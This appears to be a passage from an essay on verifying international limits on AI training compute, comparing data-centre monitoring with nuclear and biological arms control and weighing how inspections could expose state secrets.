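Large AI data centres are much easier to identify than biological weapons plants. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the biggest in November was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 megawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch, a research group, works from company announcements, permits and satellite images, and often estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. About 80% of the time, its estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Colossus 2, that range puts the true capacity between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts.

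The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 170 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

But analysts could see Obolensk from above too, and the images did not show who was giving the orders. Several companies may share a data centre, as Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI do at Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. The site has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100 chips. If each can do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could do 10^26 in under three days, while Horinger would need about five weeks. Inspectors could know where both sites were and still not know whether either had broken a limit.

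Epoch generally tracks sites that will use at least about 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. At the efficiency of Horinger and Colossus 2, 100 megawatts can power the equivalent of roughly 50,000 to 120,000 H100 chips. The draft treaty would control groups of more than 16. Satellite images can help with the largest sites, but a strict agreement would have to cover thousands of smaller ones.

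Recent progress in algorithms also weakens the comparison with nuclear materials. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that his company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these had advanced the state of the art. He thought better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders usually overestimated the company's training compute.

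A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of those models. The draft treaty's limit is 100 times lower, but it would also become less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could match one of today's 10^26 runs in a little over four years. The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not fall in this way, so nuclear inspectors have a more stable quantity to measure.

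Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a limit on chips would probably slow their discoveries. But inspectors could not use the limit to find out what the researchers had already discovered. Such knowledge is more like a microbial culture than a missile, since it takes up little space and is easy to copy.

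Released products are a poor guide to what AI companies have built. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had no treaty obligation to declare these models, but an inspector who tested only public products would have missed them. The report was largely about employees' fears, which suggests that staff can be a useful source even at secretive companies, though someone in a secret military project would take a much greater risk by talking.

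Nuclear inspectors have another advantage, because they can often directly measure what a treaty bans. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that no comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will be harmful. Inspectors can count computing operations, but the count is only a rough proxy for danger.

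Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), was more hopeful. It concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had overcome. The preparations included secure ways to inspect chips and a first, incomplete system that governments could quickly extend. The conclusion applied to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, so it becomes less reassuring as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

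### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because a state must show enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a war. Daley describes this trade-off in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The trade-off is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building and outsiders cannot tell them apart without going in.

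Ballistic missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermentation vessel may hold beer, vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector who gets close enough to find out may also learn a company's trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites, but a single one may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors checking compliance with a limit on AI training could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its shortages are.

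The effect is easy to add to the calculation for AI limits. An agreement was worth making when its expected benefit, (1 − *p*) × *B*, exceeded the expected loss from cheating, *p* × *L*. If inspections also expose secrets that cost a government *S*, the condition becomes

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L* + *S*

Suppose a government gains 10 from an agreement if the other side complies and loses 90 if it cheats, and the chance of cheating is 20%. The expected benefit is 8 and the expected loss is 18, so the government refuses. If inspections catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from 90 to 20, the expected loss falls to 4. The government then accepts if exposing its own secrets to inspectors does less than 4 in harm. If the harm is 6, it refuses, even though the inspections would have caught cheating in time. Both governments must accept the agreement, so the one with more to hide can block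 it.

Technical proposals aim to reduce *S* without weakening the checks. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposes special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both countries have verified and can use for such calculations.

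Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of a small computing centre. The inspectors would provide and guard the machines so they could trust the results. The inspected state would guard the outer room and control everything that left it, perhaps letting out only a yes-or-no answer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar separation, in which taps would collect records at the data centre and computers with no outside connection would later analyse a random sample.

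Biological inspectors never had a way to check for weapons work without risking the exposure of legitimate secrets. At Pfizer's plants in 1994, they could look for weapons work only by entering buildings that also held trade secrets. AI work consists of data and calculations, so engineers have a better chance of designing checks that show whether a state is complying without revealing its secrets. No one has yet proven that such checks would work against a capable state.

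Daley thinks even a good system might leak sensitive information. A long series of individually harmless reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts used AI to combine them with satellite images and hiring records. A state worried about this would release less information, and its rival would then become more suspicious and demand more access. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, but he wants monitoring channels that collect only evidence of compliance and let the inspected state check what inspectors have kept.

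Technology also cannot settle how much uncertainty a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. Kissinger made a similar political judgement when he accepted a ban on biological weapons that could not be verified.

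Daley recommends that American and Chinese engineers test monitoring systems together before their governments commit to negotiating positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. He thinks AI will require much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin with parallel national trials or unofficial exercises.
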